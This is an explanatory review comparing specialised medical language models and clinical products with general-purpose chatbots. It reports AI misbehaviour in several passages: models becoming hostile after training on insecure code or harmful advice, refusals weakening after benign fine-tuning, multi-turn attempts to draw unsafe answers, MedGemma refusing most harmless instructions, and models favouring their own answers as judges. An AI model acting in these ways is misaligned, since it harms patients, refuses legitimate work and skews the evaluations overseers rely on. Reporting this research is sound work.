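### A medical model that was worse with medical words

Explaining things to patients requires knowing which words they won't understand. Keng and Sun (2026), in *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models*, tested two models on medical jargon, using sentences from medical records. In one task, the model had to choose the right definition of a term such as "hydromyelia" from five options. In the other, it had to decide whether a word in a sentence was jargon, meaning a word a layperson probably wouldn't understand.

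The general-purpose Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 76.1% on definitions, and UltraMedical, a medically tuned model from the same family, scored 74.1%, a difference small enough to be chance. On spotting jargon, the general model scored 58.8% and UltraMedical 53.1%, where guessing would give 50%. The two models gave different answers on 565 items, and UltraMedical was wrong on 368 of them. In all but one of those errors, it labelled an ordinary word as jargon. Its mistakes on this task included "tablet" and "addiction".

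UltraMedical was also more overconfident on both tasks. When a well-calibrated model gives answers with 80% confidence, about 80% of them should be right. UltraMedical's accuracy fell short of its confidence, especially when its confidence was highest. This could matter more in a clinic than a few points of accuracy, since staff might reasonably check only the answers with low confidence.

To explain this, Keng and Sun split each model's output into contributions from its internal components and found that mostly the same components carried the useful information in both. But UltraMedical gave much more weight to a few components that favour the answer "jargon". Turning those down, without any retraining, raised its score from 53.1% to 56.1%. At least in this case, medical tuning seems to have changed how the model weights information it already had. However, the method measures only each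 component's direct effect on the output, so it could miss other changes.

This comparison covers only one pair of models, and UltraMedical's developers chose its training data and methods for other purposes. Keng and Sun tried to train their own medical version for a better-controlled comparison, but the results were too unreliable to use. Their study is a good reason not to assume that a medical model will be better with medical language, but it is much weaker evidence that medical training itself makes models worse at it.

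### A small study in favour of a specialised product

Studies by clinicians often compare a finished product with well-known chatbots instead. In *Domain-Specific vs. General-Purpose Large Language Models in Orthodontics*, Aksakallı, Giray and Temel (2026) put 14 questions to AlimGPT, which they describe as their own model, and to GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and Llama 3. Four orthodontists rated the answers without knowing which model had written them.

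AlimGPT averaged 6.16 out of 7 for usefulness, while the others scored between 5.46 and 5.64. It also scored highest for reliability, at 6.36 against 5.64 to 5.77, although its lead over GPT-4o was not significant there. Ratings of overall quality and presentation did not differ significantly. The orthodontists thought AlimGPT was better at detailed treatment decisions, such as how to close an open bite with aligners, while all four models explained basic terms satisfactorily.

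Blinding the raters was a strength of the study, and their usefulness scores agreed fairly well. But the study cannot show that specialised training works. AlimGPT runs on OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo and searches 25 orthodontic textbooks and a database of recent articles. The other models had no documents to search, and Aksakallı and colleagues acknowledge that this alone might explain the result. They also mention training on more than 300 million tokens and feedback from orthodontists, but do not explain how either changed the model. A fairer test would have included GPT-4 Turbo both on its own and with the same textbooks.

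When the study appeared in April 2026, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro had also already replaced the versions of the rival chatbots it tested. The result is decent evidence that these four orthodontists would have preferred AlimGPT to those older chatbots for questions of this kind, but it offers almost no guidance on whether an orthodontist should choose AlimGPT over a current general-purpose model given the same books. Comparisons involving larger clinical products, such as OpenEvidence, often have the same problem.

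### Law and finance

The comparisons so far do not show what specialised training would do for a law firm or a bank. In *Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models*, Paramkusham (2026) trained models for law and finance as well as healthcare, and compared them with their starting models. The legal examples came from court decisions and contracts, and the financial ones from questions about finance and sentences labelled by sentiment.

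On a test of common false beliefs, Gemma-2 2B's score fell by 5.6 to 6.9 points after healthcare or finance training, while Llama 3.2 1B's rose by about 2 points after legal or finance training. The same financial examples therefore had opposite effects on the two models' truthfulness. Both models are very small, and the results might not hold for larger ones.

The test did not measure whether the models had become better at reviewing a contract or answering an investor's question, which is what a firm would most want to know. The medical results do not show this either, and they are even weaker evidence about mental health support, where how a model conducts a conversation probably matters more than what it can recall in an examination.

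### Forgetting, and skills that go missing

In machine learning, forgetting means that a model loses an ability when it is trained further. It happens because the same weights serve many tasks. Training on medical examples changes weights that the model also uses for other tasks, and unless the training includes those tasks too, nothing corrects the changes that harm them. In the experiment by Kaplan and colleagues, learning new facts damaged the recall of old ones.

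In early tests, Warner and colleagues noticed that medical models and small models were more likely to ignore instructions about the format of an answer. A model might pick the right option but write a sentence when the prompt asked for a letter. The researchers wrote grading software that accepts such answers, which is fair if the aim is to measure medical knowledge, but it means the win rates above miss some of the damage to instruction-following. A hospital system that expects a single letter, or a form with every field in the right place, would tolerate fewer formatting errors. Doll and colleagues saw a related loss in their German models.

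Baichuan-M3 seems to have lost the ability to call tools. Warner and colleagues gave some models a calculator and a way to run small programs, then asked them to work out medical scores and doses. To use these tools, a model has to write a correctly formatted call. On 77 questions, Baichuan-M3 did worse with the tools available than without them, and in 96% of those cases it made no call at all. Several general-purpose models also underused their tools, so this does not prove that medical training was the cause, but the researchers think Baichuan-M3 probably lost the ability during its additional training.

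This loss could be serious because Hokkaido's chatbot does best when the model runs its own searches, and each search depends on calls of this kind. A hospital that switched to a medical model without checking for this problem could end up with a chatbot that has slightly more medical skill but can't search the hospital's own documents.

### Weaker refusals after harmless training

Developers train general-purpose models to refuse dangerous requests, but later training can undo some of this even when none of the new examples is harmful. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues trained Llama-2-7b-Chat on Alpaca, a popular set of ordinary instructions and answers. The share of harmful requests the model complied with rose from about 0.3% to 16%.

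One explanation, from later research that Paramkusham cites, is that safety training often affects mainly the first few tokens of an answer. The model then usually continues as it began, for example by refusing after an apology. Training on thousands of answers that start helping immediately could therefore weaken refusals, even if every answer is good medical advice.

Medical models show this loss in some tests but not in others. *JMedEthicBench* (2026) is a Japanese test in which users try to lead a model into unsafe medical answers over several turns. It includes two II-Medical models and the Qwen3 models they were trained from. The safety score fell from 5.60 in the starting model to 4.50 in the medical model at 8 billion parameters, and from 6.40 to 4.85 at 32 billion, so the larger model lost more.

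*Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (Nakao and Takemoto, 2026) tested a larger sample of models and found no consistent effect from medical training. The study simulated a robot in a patient's room and gave the model controlling it 270 instructions that breach the American Medical Association's principles of ethics, such as ignoring an emergency alarm or showing a patient's records on the television. A language model judged whether each response broke the principles. The 14 medical models had an average violation rate 3.4 percentage points lower than their general-purpose counterparts, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.451). Seven of the 14 had a lower rate than their counterparts.

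That average hides large differences between training recipes. The UltraMedical models, one of which did so badly with jargon, broke the principles less often than their general counterparts. Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and the Aloe models broke them more often. MedGemma was worse than Gemma at 4 billion weights and better at 27 billion. A hospital will use one of these models, not all 14, so the average doesn't show that medical training is harmless to safety.

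The choice of starting model may matter more than the medical training. In the same test, the median violation rate was 72.8% for open-weight models and 23.7% for proprietary ones, and newer and larger models were generally safer. A hospital that needs a model it can run itself therefore has to check how safe that model was before medical training. When Nakao and Takemoto gave the least safe models a short reminder in the prompt to behave responsibly, their violation rate fell only from 90.1% to 84.6%, and MedGemma 4B, a small model, refused 96.3% of harmless instructions, up from 7.0%.

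Refusing harmful requests is only one part of safety. *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026) compares Qwen3-8B with a medically tuned version on 40 pairs of cases that differ only in the patient's demographic details. The tuned version gave biased judgements in 13 pairs and the starting model in 6. With so few pairs, chance could explain the difference, but the tuned version also did worse on every other safety measure in the study, including handling contradictory information. A model that treats patients differently for irrelevant reasons breaches a basic norm of medicine, and a test of refusals would not detect this bias.

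In Paramkusham's experiments, training for a profession raised the share of harmful requests that succeeded by only 3.3 percentage points on average. The largest increase was 10.3 points, for Gemma-2 2B after healthcare training. An earlier version of the scoring had inflated one model's failure rate several times over. The software searched answers for phrases such as "I can't", but missed them when the model used a curly apostrophe, so it counted many refusals as compliance.

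*Lost in Refusal* (2026) cites earlier research showing that fine-tuning on harmless data changes a model's safety by different amounts in different languages, and examines whether automatic safety checkers measure those changes reliably. A German or Japanese hospital should therefore test a chatbot's refusals in the language its staff use, and have people read some of the answers.

The simplest repair developers have proposed is to mix examples of safe behaviour into the professional training data. This did not work in Paramkusham's experiments. Adding answers from a well-known set of human preferences raised the success rate of harmful requests by 9.6 points on average, and a separate round of preference tuning on the same set made no real difference. The answers in that set may have been poor examples for these models, so the result does not rule out the method, but developers cannot assume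 that adding safety examples will solve the problem.

### Emergent misalignment

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which it answered coding requests with insecure code without telling the user about the flaws. They then tested it on a selected set of open-ended questions unrelated to programming. About 20% of the time, it gave harmful or hostile answers, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o almost never did. The title refers to this spread from narrow bad examples to unrelated behaviour.

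Bad professional advice can have the same effect. For *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues trained models on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous suggestions about extreme sports. Some of the resulting models gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions up to 40% of the time, and even a model with half a billion weights showed the effect. The medical examples gave advice that could hurt a patient who followed it, but did not mention power, crime or hatred of people.

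A plausible explanation is that a model can fit such examples either by learning many separate errors about medicine or by becoming more like a character who gives harmful advice. The second change is simpler, and it affects everything else the model writes. Researchers at OpenAI found some support for this in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). Patterns of internal activity associated with morally dubious characters became stronger in the affected models. Further training on a few hundred good examples largely restored their behaviour.

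Careful professional data is different because the answers are meant to help and are mostly right. Betley and colleagues found in two controls that a model trained on secure code did not become misaligned, and neither did one trained on the insecure code when the user in the training examples had asked for it for a computer security class. So the flawed code alone was not enough to cause the misalignment. It seems to have mattered that the original examples showed an assistant harming someone who trusted it.

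A few honest mistakes by a clinician are therefore unlikely to turn a medical model hostile, and these experiments used training sets made up largely or entirely of bad answers. The risk is more realistic for a developer who collects old consultations or online forum answers without having anyone read them, since a batch of dangerous advice could get in unnoticed. Having clinicians check the examples is a good defence against that, but not against weaker refusals or lost skills, which harmless examples can also cause. Even a hospital with excellent training data therefore needs to repeat the tests for both on the finished model.

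## Specialised clinical products compared with general-purpose chatbots

Doctors rarely choose between a specialised model and the model it was built from, because companies offer them finished products. OpenEvidence answers clinicians' questions with references to the medical literature, and is free to verified American clinicians because it carries advertising. UpToDate Expert AI does a similar job for subscribers to UpToDate, a clinical reference work. In June 2026 two studies compared such products with leading general-purpose models. The general-purpose models performed better in one study and OpenEvidence in the other.

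### General-purpose models ahead at NYU

Vishwanath, Alyakin and colleagues (2026) at the hospital group NYU Langone compared both of these products with three general-purpose models (Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2). Their paper, *General-Purpose Large Language Models Outperform Specialized Clinical AI Tools on Medical Benchmarks*, appeared in *Nature Medicine* on 12 June. AI models graded responses to 500 HealthBench conversations against physicians' rubrics. GPT-5.2 scored 88.0, the other two general-purpose models 79.3 and 77.0, and the two clinical products 62.6 and 61.3. The general-purpose models also did better on 500 MedQA questions.

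The study changed considerably before publication, as its *Peer Review File* shows. The first version, *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), used only those two public benchmarks and no human graders. A reviewer objected that OpenAI had made HealthBench as well as the model that graded the answers and one of the winning models. The researchers replaced the single grading model with three models from different companies, which decided by majority. They also added 100 questions that clinicians had asked NYU Langone's internal version of GPT during their work, and now treat the results on these as their main evidence.

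Twelve physicians graded the answers to the real questions without knowing which system had written them. Three physicians marked each answer from 1 to 4 for correctness, completeness, safety and clarity. The researchers included Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results, as a baseline.

| System | Average mark | Questions refused |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.62 | 1–3% |
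| GPT-5.2 | 3.54 | 1–3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.52 | 1–3% |
| Google AI Overviews | 3.27 | 6% |
| OpenEvidence | 3.24 | 1–3% |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 3.17 | 19% |

UpToDate's average depends heavily on how the physicians marked its refusals. If they gave each one the lowest mark, the answers it did give averaged about 3.7, roughly level with the general models. In that case, UpToDate answers well, and its average is lower because it declines one question in five.

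OpenEvidence scored lowest for clarity, at 2.84. Vishwanath and colleagues concluded that its weakness was communication, not knowledge. Physicians could comment when they gave a low mark, and their comments suggest that this conclusion is slightly too favourable. OpenEvidence drew 13 of the 18 complaints about disorganised answers, but also 12 of the 33 about missing safety information. The systems did not differ significantly on a separate yes-or-no question about harmful content.

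Physicians who marked the same answer agreed only slightly more than they would have by chance, although their marks were usually within one point of each other. The average marks are more reliable than the individual ones, and all 12 physicians ranked the general models above the clinical products.

### OpenEvidence ahead in a larger study

Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, compared OpenEvidence with GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8. They used 620 questions that doctors had typed into OpenEvidence during one week in June, a collection they named Real-POCQi. The 149 physicians who took part judged pairs of answers to questions in their own specialties, again without knowing the source, and said which was better on five measures.

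The results are margins, meaning the percentage of comparisons a system won minus the percentage it lost. Zero means that it won as often as it lost. OpenEvidence had these margins against the three general models together:

| Measure | Text only (main result) | With citations shown | HealthBench questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 24.7 | 35.7 | 14.1 |
| Clinical usefulness | 29.6 | 46.2 | 24.7 |
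| Quality of sources | 38.8 | 59.3 | 27.6 |
| Completeness | 30.9 | 51.6 | 18.8 |
| Ease of checking | 26.2 | 59.7 | 25.3 |

Physicians judged OpenEvidence more accurate than GPT-5.5, the weakest of the three, in 45.0% of comparisons and less accurate in 14.7%, and saw no difference in the remaining 40.3%. When Feng and colleagues counted only verdicts of "much better", the overall accuracy margin fell from 25 points to 9.6.

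### Where the questions came from

The obvious explanation is that each study took its questions from users of the type of tool it found better, and doctors may take different problems to different tools. In *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026), Adam Rodman, a physician who directs AI programmes at an academic centre, says he uses OpenEvidence for simple lookups, such as a drug dose, and a general model for a second opinion on difficult cases. Feng and colleagues left out follow-up questions and requests for translation, documentation or summaries, so their test covers only part of what doctors ask chatbots to do.

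OpenEvidence may also have had an advantage because the questions came from its own users. Feng and colleagues say the result should not be very surprising, since the company had tuned its product to those users. If the company learned from what they asked and liked, the product would be better suited to more questions from them.

Eric Oermann, the senior researcher on the NYU study, suggested another difference to Palmer (2026), in *Clinical chatbots are taking medicine by storm. Should doctors trust them?* He said that NYU's doctors asked short questions and that the OpenEvidence questions were far longer. That may be true on average, but the 20 examples that Feng and colleagues print are each a single sentence or phrase, such as one asking what size distinguishes a lung nodule from a mass.

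The HealthBench results count against this explanation. Feng and colleagues also gave their physicians 187 HealthBench questions, which did not come from OpenEvidence's users, and OpenEvidence still won on every measure. Its accuracy margin was smaller, 14.1 points instead of 24.7, so the choice of questions may have helped it somewhat, but both estimates are imprecise enough that the difference could be chance. Both studies used HealthBench questions and still disagreed about which products were better, so for those questions at least, the disagreement probably comes from how the researchers obtained or graded the answers.

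### Who graded the answers, and how

Vishwanath and colleagues used the same three general models they were testing as judges of the HealthBench answers. Peter Bonis, chief medical officer at the company that owns UpToDate, told Palmer that such judges tend to reward "family resemblance".

There is good evidence that models acting as judges favour their own answers. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer the Real-POCQi questions and then rank all eight answers without being told which model wrote each one. Each model ranked its own answers higher than the other judges did, by 1.22 places on average. Better answers would not explain this gap, because it compares different judges' rankings of the same answer. Giving the judges a rubric did not remove the bias.

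But self-preference is probably not enough to explain the HealthBench scores. In the NYU study, each general model had only one vote in three on its own answers. Feng and colleagues also had three general models judge the pairs of answers their physicians had seen, and these judges generally agreed with the physicians that OpenEvidence was best. The judges and physicians disagreed about the rest of the ranking, partly because GPT-5.5 rated its own answers much too highly.

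The rubrics may matter more than the judges, since physicians comparing two answers do not have to follow a list of criteria. Kucharski reports in *Benchmark bickering* that OpenEvidence complained that one of its answers had scored 20% worse for lacking a particular email header. HealthBench also includes patients' questions, and a reviewer of the NYU study doubted that it was fair to mark a product for clinicians on how it communicates with the public.

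None of this explains the results on the 100 NYU questions, which physicians graded. Feng and colleagues point out that their graders were specialists in the topic, while the NYU study is not known to have matched graders to topics. A cardiologist should be better than other physicians at spotting a fluent mistake about the heart. Marzyeh Ghassemi, a researcher at MIT, told Spichak that the NYU grading would favour the general models because they are more fluent and conversational. This is plausible, but testing it would require specialists and non-specialists to grade the same answers. Feng and colleagues' matched graders did not agree closely, with a kappa between physicians judging the same pair of 0.23 to 0.38 on four measures and 0.09 on ease of checking.

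### What the graders saw

The NYU physicians saw each system's answers in its own style, and one of the four marks was for clarity. A reviewer suggested matching the answers' length or format. Vishwanath and colleagues reasonably refused, because a doctor has to read the answer as the product presents it. Feng and colleagues showed both answers in identical formatting and did not ask about clarity. Their study therefore excluded much of what had lowered OpenEvidence's marks at NYU.

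Clarity can explain only part of the gap. If the average in the NYU table weights the four marks equally, OpenEvidence averaged about 3.37 on the other three, which is closer to the general models' overall averages but still below them.

Feng and colleagues asked about sources and ease of checking, which suit a product built around references. OpenEvidence still won among the two-thirds of physicians who saw no citations, so citations were not the whole reason. Its margins were much larger among the physicians who saw them, even for accuracy, although citations do not make the text of an answer more accurate. They may have helped physicians check the answer, made it more persuasive or revealed which product it came from.

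Answer length made little difference to which product won. OpenEvidence's answers were about as long as Claude's and Gemini's, and its accuracy margin was positive even when its answer was the shorter one. Length does help to explain why GPT-5.5 came last. GPT-5.5 gave the shorter answer in 83% of its comparisons, and when it gave the longer one, its accuracy margin rose to about zero.

The two studies also collected answers differently. Vishwanath and colleagues used APIs, which let software send questions automatically, for the general models, but typed every question into the clinical products' websites by hand because the companies offered no API. Feng and colleagues had API access to all four systems, and used it for OpenEvidence partly because copying from its website can cut off text or spoil the formatting. Some of the disorganisation that bothered NYU's physicians might therefore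 have come from the website or the copying.

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025), described in full later in this section, tested some clinical products both through an API and by hand on the website. The answers collected by hand scored lower in every case where both were available. The two sets were collected up to a few months apart, so product updates could account for the difference. If the difference is real, though, it would help to explain why OpenEvidence did worse at NYU, and it would mean that API tests overstate how well the products perform for most doctors, who use the website.

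New versions of the general models cannot alone explain the reversal, because the same version, Gemini 3.1 Pro, did better than OpenEvidence in one study and worse in the other. Vishwanath and colleagues collected OpenEvidence's answers to the real questions in February, and the product may have improved by June. It has no public version numbers, so outsiders cannot tell whether it did.

The timing was less fair on the public benchmarks, because the clinical products' answers dated from September to November 2025 and the general models' from February 2026. But GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had already beaten the products in the study's first version, so the delay did not create the general models' lead.

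### Contamination and conflicts of interest

OpenEvidence objected most strongly to contamination, where a model has seen a test's questions and answers during training. MedQA and HealthBench are both public, and the reviewers raised the same problem. Daniel Nadler, OpenEvidence's founder, said the company had chosen not to train on such material. But as Kucharski points out, the company had earlier treated such tests as meaningful when it advertised a perfect score on the American medical licensing examination.

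Contamination could have inflated the general models' scores on the public benchmarks, but not on the NYU questions, which had never been public. OpenEvidence also complained that the researchers added these questions only after the reviewers' criticism, but this is a weak objection, since reviewers are supposed to ask for better evidence. UpToDate's complaint that others cannot reproduce the test is stronger, because the researchers released their grading guide but only a sample of the questions. Feng and colleagues released all their questions, answers and ratings, so anyone can have the answers graded again.

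Both studies also raise questions about conflicts of interest. OpenEvidence accused the NYU researchers of an undisclosed conflict and asked the journal to retract the paper. It said they had wanted access to its API for a competing medical AI of their own, and that the paper "coincidentally appeared" after it refused. Oermann replied that they had disclosed their relevant interests as the journal and the hospital required. The physicians who marked the answers did not know which system had produced them, so a conflict would matter mainly for how the researchers chose the 100 questions, which OpenEvidence says they never properly explained.

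The other study came about because OpenEvidence approached Feng's team three days after the NYU paper appeared. The company supplied the questions, helped plan the data collection, sent out the survey and paid the physicians. None of the researchers works for the company. They fixed their analysis in advance and ran it without knowing which system was which.

Those precautions limit bias in the analysis, but not in the selection of physicians. OpenEvidence emailed 12,000 physicians, and 149 completed the survey. Those who responded may have viewed the company more favourably than those who didn't. About half had OpenEvidence accounts, and they favoured its answers on accuracy by 33.8 points, compared with 22.6 points among the rest. Familiarity probably widened the margin, but physicians without accounts also preferred OpenEvidence's answers.

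### NOHARM: counting dangerous omissions

A third group, mainly from Stanford and Harvard, asked how often the advice could seriously hurt a patient. Wu and colleagues' benchmark, NOHARM, has 100 cases based on written questions that primary care doctors at Stanford had sent to specialists. It also has 1,000 variants of those cases, which change details that should not affect the advice.

For each case, the researchers listed the actions a doctor might plausibly take, 4,249 across all cases. Three physicians, at least two of them specialists, rated each action from 1 to 9 on whether its benefits outweighed its harms. For a simple urinary infection, the right actions would include a urine test, a suitable antibiotic and advice on when to come back, while prescribing opioids would be wrong. Leaving out an action rated 7 or more is an error of omission, and recommending one rated 3 or less is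 an error of commission. An error counts as severe only if all three physicians gave the action the most extreme rating.

This is closer to a professional norm than a HealthBench score is, because missing a vital test does much more harm than missing a useful detail. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions.

The July 2026 version covers 20 recent general-purpose models and four clinical products: OpenEvidence, Doximity, AMBOSS and Glass Health. Palmer reports that the clinical products made severe errors in 2.9% to 5.4% of cases, and the general-purpose models in 8.9% to 24.6%. Doing nothing would have been a severe error in 37% of cases. The study does not include UpToDate, so the NYU results remain the main evidence about it here.

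The clinical products' lead over general-purpose chatbots is fairly new. In the first version of the benchmark, from December 2025, Gemini 2.5 Flash made 11.8 severe errors per 100 cases and AMBOSS made 11.9, according to PPC Land's *Stanford study finds AI medical models make severe clinical errors*. The researchers have since revised the benchmark, so the drop in AMBOSS's error rate does not measure how much the product improved.

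Contamination is unlikely to explain the newer result. The researchers published some cases and kept the rest private. When they trained two models on the public cases, those models scored almost perfectly on them but not on the private ones, and no system in the comparison showed that pattern. The automatic grader, built from Gemini models, agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with one another. Any bias towards Gemini models should have helped the general-purpose models, but they still scored lower.

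However, the grader often counted an action as missing when the answer implied it without stating it, so a product that spells out every follow-up step has an advantage over one that leaves obvious steps to the doctor. Most of the cases were puzzling but not urgent, so the results may not apply to emergencies or hospital wards.

A recent result on emergencies favours OpenEvidence. *OpenEvidence errs on the safe side in a structured test* (Jia, Omar and colleagues, 2026) examined its advice on how urgently patients need care. An earlier test had found that ChatGPT Health, a consumer product, underestimated 51.6% of true emergencies, but that figure is a poor basis for comparison. OpenAI objected that the test had stopped the chatbot from asking questions, and that most of the failures came from one scenario.

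The four products in NOHARM did not differ significantly. AMBOSS's *Independent benchmark* (2026) nevertheless reports that AMBOSS ranked first, and it names the other three products as ranking below it. A hospital choosing among the four would do better to compare price, privacy and how well each one fits its doctors' work.

How doctors use the advice may matter more than which product they buy. Wu and colleagues also ran a randomised trial in which 101 American physicians each wrote plans for six cases, with or without AI. Access to GPT-5.4 improved their plans, but they often left out good recommendations from the chatbot. If they had included them all, the results would have been better than both their actual plans and the chatbot's. Accepting every suggestion can still be unsafe. Kucharski describes a study of nearly 1,500 visits to Kenyan clinics in which clinicians who acted on an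 AI tool's suggestions were more likely to adopt harmful ones than beneficial ones. Neither the June studies nor NOHARM measured what happened to patients.

### What the products are made of

Neither study can separate the effect of specialised training from that of everything else in a product. The companies do not publish which model they started from, whether or how they trained it further, what their system prompts contain or how their software chooses documents, so outsiders cannot compare a product with its starting model. Feng and colleagues credit "targeted engineering and customization" for OpenEvidence's success. Vishwanath and colleagues suggest that scale and general reasoning may matter more than tuning for medicine, but acknowledge that the companies' secrecy makes the products' poor showing hard to explain.

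A clinical product can run on a general-purpose model, as the orthodontic chatbot AlimGPT does. The general models in both June studies could search the web, so retrieval was not unique to the clinical products. Those studies compared a company's chosen medical sources with whatever sources a general model found online.

In NOHARM, when the researchers added an instruction and an example that encouraged complete recommendations, the general models improved and the clinical products got worse. Wu and colleagues think the products already had carefully written system prompts, and that the extra text interfered with them. The added text narrowed the gap without further training, but the clinical products stayed ahead as a group.

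## Turning expert judgement into training data

The companies that sell clinical products do not publish how they use doctors' judgement, but several research teams have described their methods in detail. Experts can contribute records of their past work, example answers, choices between two answers, rubrics, or written principles that the model receives when it answers. The evidence is all medical, apart from one study of Chinese law and professional rules.

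### Records of real practice

Hospitals and online clinics already hold many conversations between doctors and patients, so developers can learn from experts without asking them for new work. In *Customizing Large Language Models for Business Context*, Wang, Zhao and Sun (2023) fine-tuned an open-weight model on doctors' records from a leading online consultation platform. They used research on medical communication to select records that showed professionalism, clear explanation and emotional support, and added a large set of medical questions and answers.

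Thousands of people who had recently been ill took part in an online test. Medical professionals rated the starting model's accuracy 16.9% below that of human doctors, and the tuned model's 2.4% below. The gap in patient satisfaction shrank from 27.8% to 7.3%. In a separate experiment, doctors replied to patients using a model's draft. They saved 53% of their time with the tuned model and 19% with the starting model, whose drafts they found long, generic and full of irrelevant detail. The tuned model asked questions first, as the doctors in the records had done.

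Records can therefore convey norms that nobody has written down, such as when to ask and when to advise. But this experiment does not show how much of the gain came from the records, because the added questions and answers may also have helped.

The main weakness of records is that they show what doctors did, which may not be what they should have done. If busy doctors skip a question about allergies, a model trained on their conversations will probably learn to skip it too. Records also leave out much of what a doctor saw and thought. That may be why the model that Nagar and colleagues tuned on a hospital's own notes copied their style but kept failing on the assessment and the plan.

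### Forty example answers: Med-PaLM

Experts can instead write answers for the model to imitate. The best-known early case is Google's Med-PaLM, which Singhal, Azizi and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Large Language Models Encode Clinical Knowledge*. They started from Flan-PaLM, a general-purpose model with 540 billion weights. Five clinicians in the US and UK wrote answers to health questions the public might ask. The clinicians then discarded any question they felt they could not answer ideally, for instance because the necessary information was unknown, leaving only 40 examples.

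The team trained a "soft prompt" for Flan-PaLM without changing the model's weights. A soft prompt is a short series of numbers that the model receives before each question, as if they were extra words. Training adjusted these numbers until the model's answers became more like the clinicians'. Med-PaLM therefore falls between a prompted model and a specialised one.

Nine other clinicians rated answers to 140 new questions without knowing who or what had written them. Five people without medical training rated how helpful the answers were. These are the final figures, from the version in *Nature*, *Large language models encode clinical knowledge* (2023):

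| Share of answers that raters judged to | Flan-PaLM | Med-PaLM | Clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree with scientific consensus | 61.9% | 92.6% | 92.9% |
| Risk causing harm | 29.7% | 5.9% | 5.7% |
| Leave out important information | 47.6% | 15.3% | 11.1% |
| Contain incorrect or inappropriate material | 16.1% | 18.7% | 1.4% |
| Be helpful (lay raters) | 60.6% | 80.3% | 91.1% |

Forty answers cannot contain much medicine, so they seem to have changed how fully and carefully the model used the medical knowledge it already had. The rise in incorrect material amounts to about four answers and could easily be chance, but the examples clearly did not fix that problem. Singhal and colleagues suggest that Med-PaLM wrote more detailed answers, which left out less but had more room for mistakes. Only one clinician rated each answer, so the smaller differences in the table mean little.

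The clinicians' decision to discard awkward questions may also have weakened the training data. Doctors often have to respond when information is missing or nobody knows the answer, and the examples probably included few demonstrations of how to do this well.

Collecting more examples does not always help. In a pilot for *ClinAlign* (2026), Lyu, Wang and colleagues had GPT-5.1 write 9,000 answers to 3,000 HealthBench questions, guided by the physicians' rubrics and a clinician's ideal answer to each question. A small model trained on these answers improved from 41% to about 52% on the same questions, but showed no lasting improvement on 2,000 new ones. It had apparently memorised each rubric's requirements without learning the habits those requirements reflect.

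Another team had more success fine-tuning a model of the same size on a different set of medical answers. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), this raised the model's HealthBench score from 26.1 to 35.1, a larger gain than reinforcement learning produced. But its score on licensing-exam questions fell by 5.7 points. The choice of questions and answers may matter as much as the training method.

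### Choices between two answers

Recognising the better of two answers is usually easier than writing a perfect one. To learn from experts' choices, developers often use the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that every answer has a hidden score and that people tend to choose the answer with the higher score. For a question x and two answers A and B:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(x, A)) / (exp(r(x, A)) + exp(r(x, B))) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B))

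Here r(x, A) is the score of answer A to question x, and exp is the exponential function. The logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)), turns any number into a probability. If the two scores are equal, each answer wins half the time. If A's score is 1 higher, A wins about 73% of the time.

The older form of preference tuning estimates these scores with a reward model and penalises the chatbot for straying too far from the model it started as. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) removes the need for the reward model. It proves that, for a chatbot that balances score and penalty perfectly, an answer's score depends on how much more likely the chatbot is to give that answer than the original model was, and on a term that is the same for every answer to that question. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two scores, so the shared term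 cancels out and the chatbot can learn directly from the pairs.

For each pair, training tries to reduce this number, called the loss:

loss = −log σ( β × log(π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)) − β × log(π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)) )

- x is the question, y_w is the chosen answer (the winner) and y_l is the rejected one (the loser).
- π(y | x) is the probability that the model in training gives answer y to question x.
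- π_ref(y | x) is the same probability for the reference model, a frozen copy from before preference tuning.
- β (beta) is a positive number that the developer sets. It comes from the penalty for straying, and a larger β keeps the model closer to the reference model.
- log is the natural logarithm, and σ is the logistic function above.

Suppose that β is 0.1 and that, partway through training, the log-ratio is +2 for the chosen answer and −1 for the rejected one. The model has become about 7.4 times as likely as the reference model to give the chosen answer, and only 0.37 times as likely to give the rejected one. The loss for this pair is:

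0.1 × 2 − 0.1 × (−1) = 0.3

σ(0.3) ≈ 0.574

−log(0.574) ≈ 0.55

At the start of training the two models are identical, so both log-ratios are 0 and the loss is −log(0.5), or about 0.69. The loss on this pair has since fallen to 0.55. Training also corrects the model more strongly on pairs it still ranks the wrong way round. The correction for this pair has a weight of 0.43, down from 0.5 at the start, and the weight would approach 1 for a pair the model ranked very badly.

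The formula does not represent why an answer lost or how much the reason mattered. A rejected answer that could kill a patient counts the same as one that was slightly too long. The formula also assumes that each answer has a single score, which is a problem when groups of experts disagree.

### Supervised and preference tuning on clinical tasks

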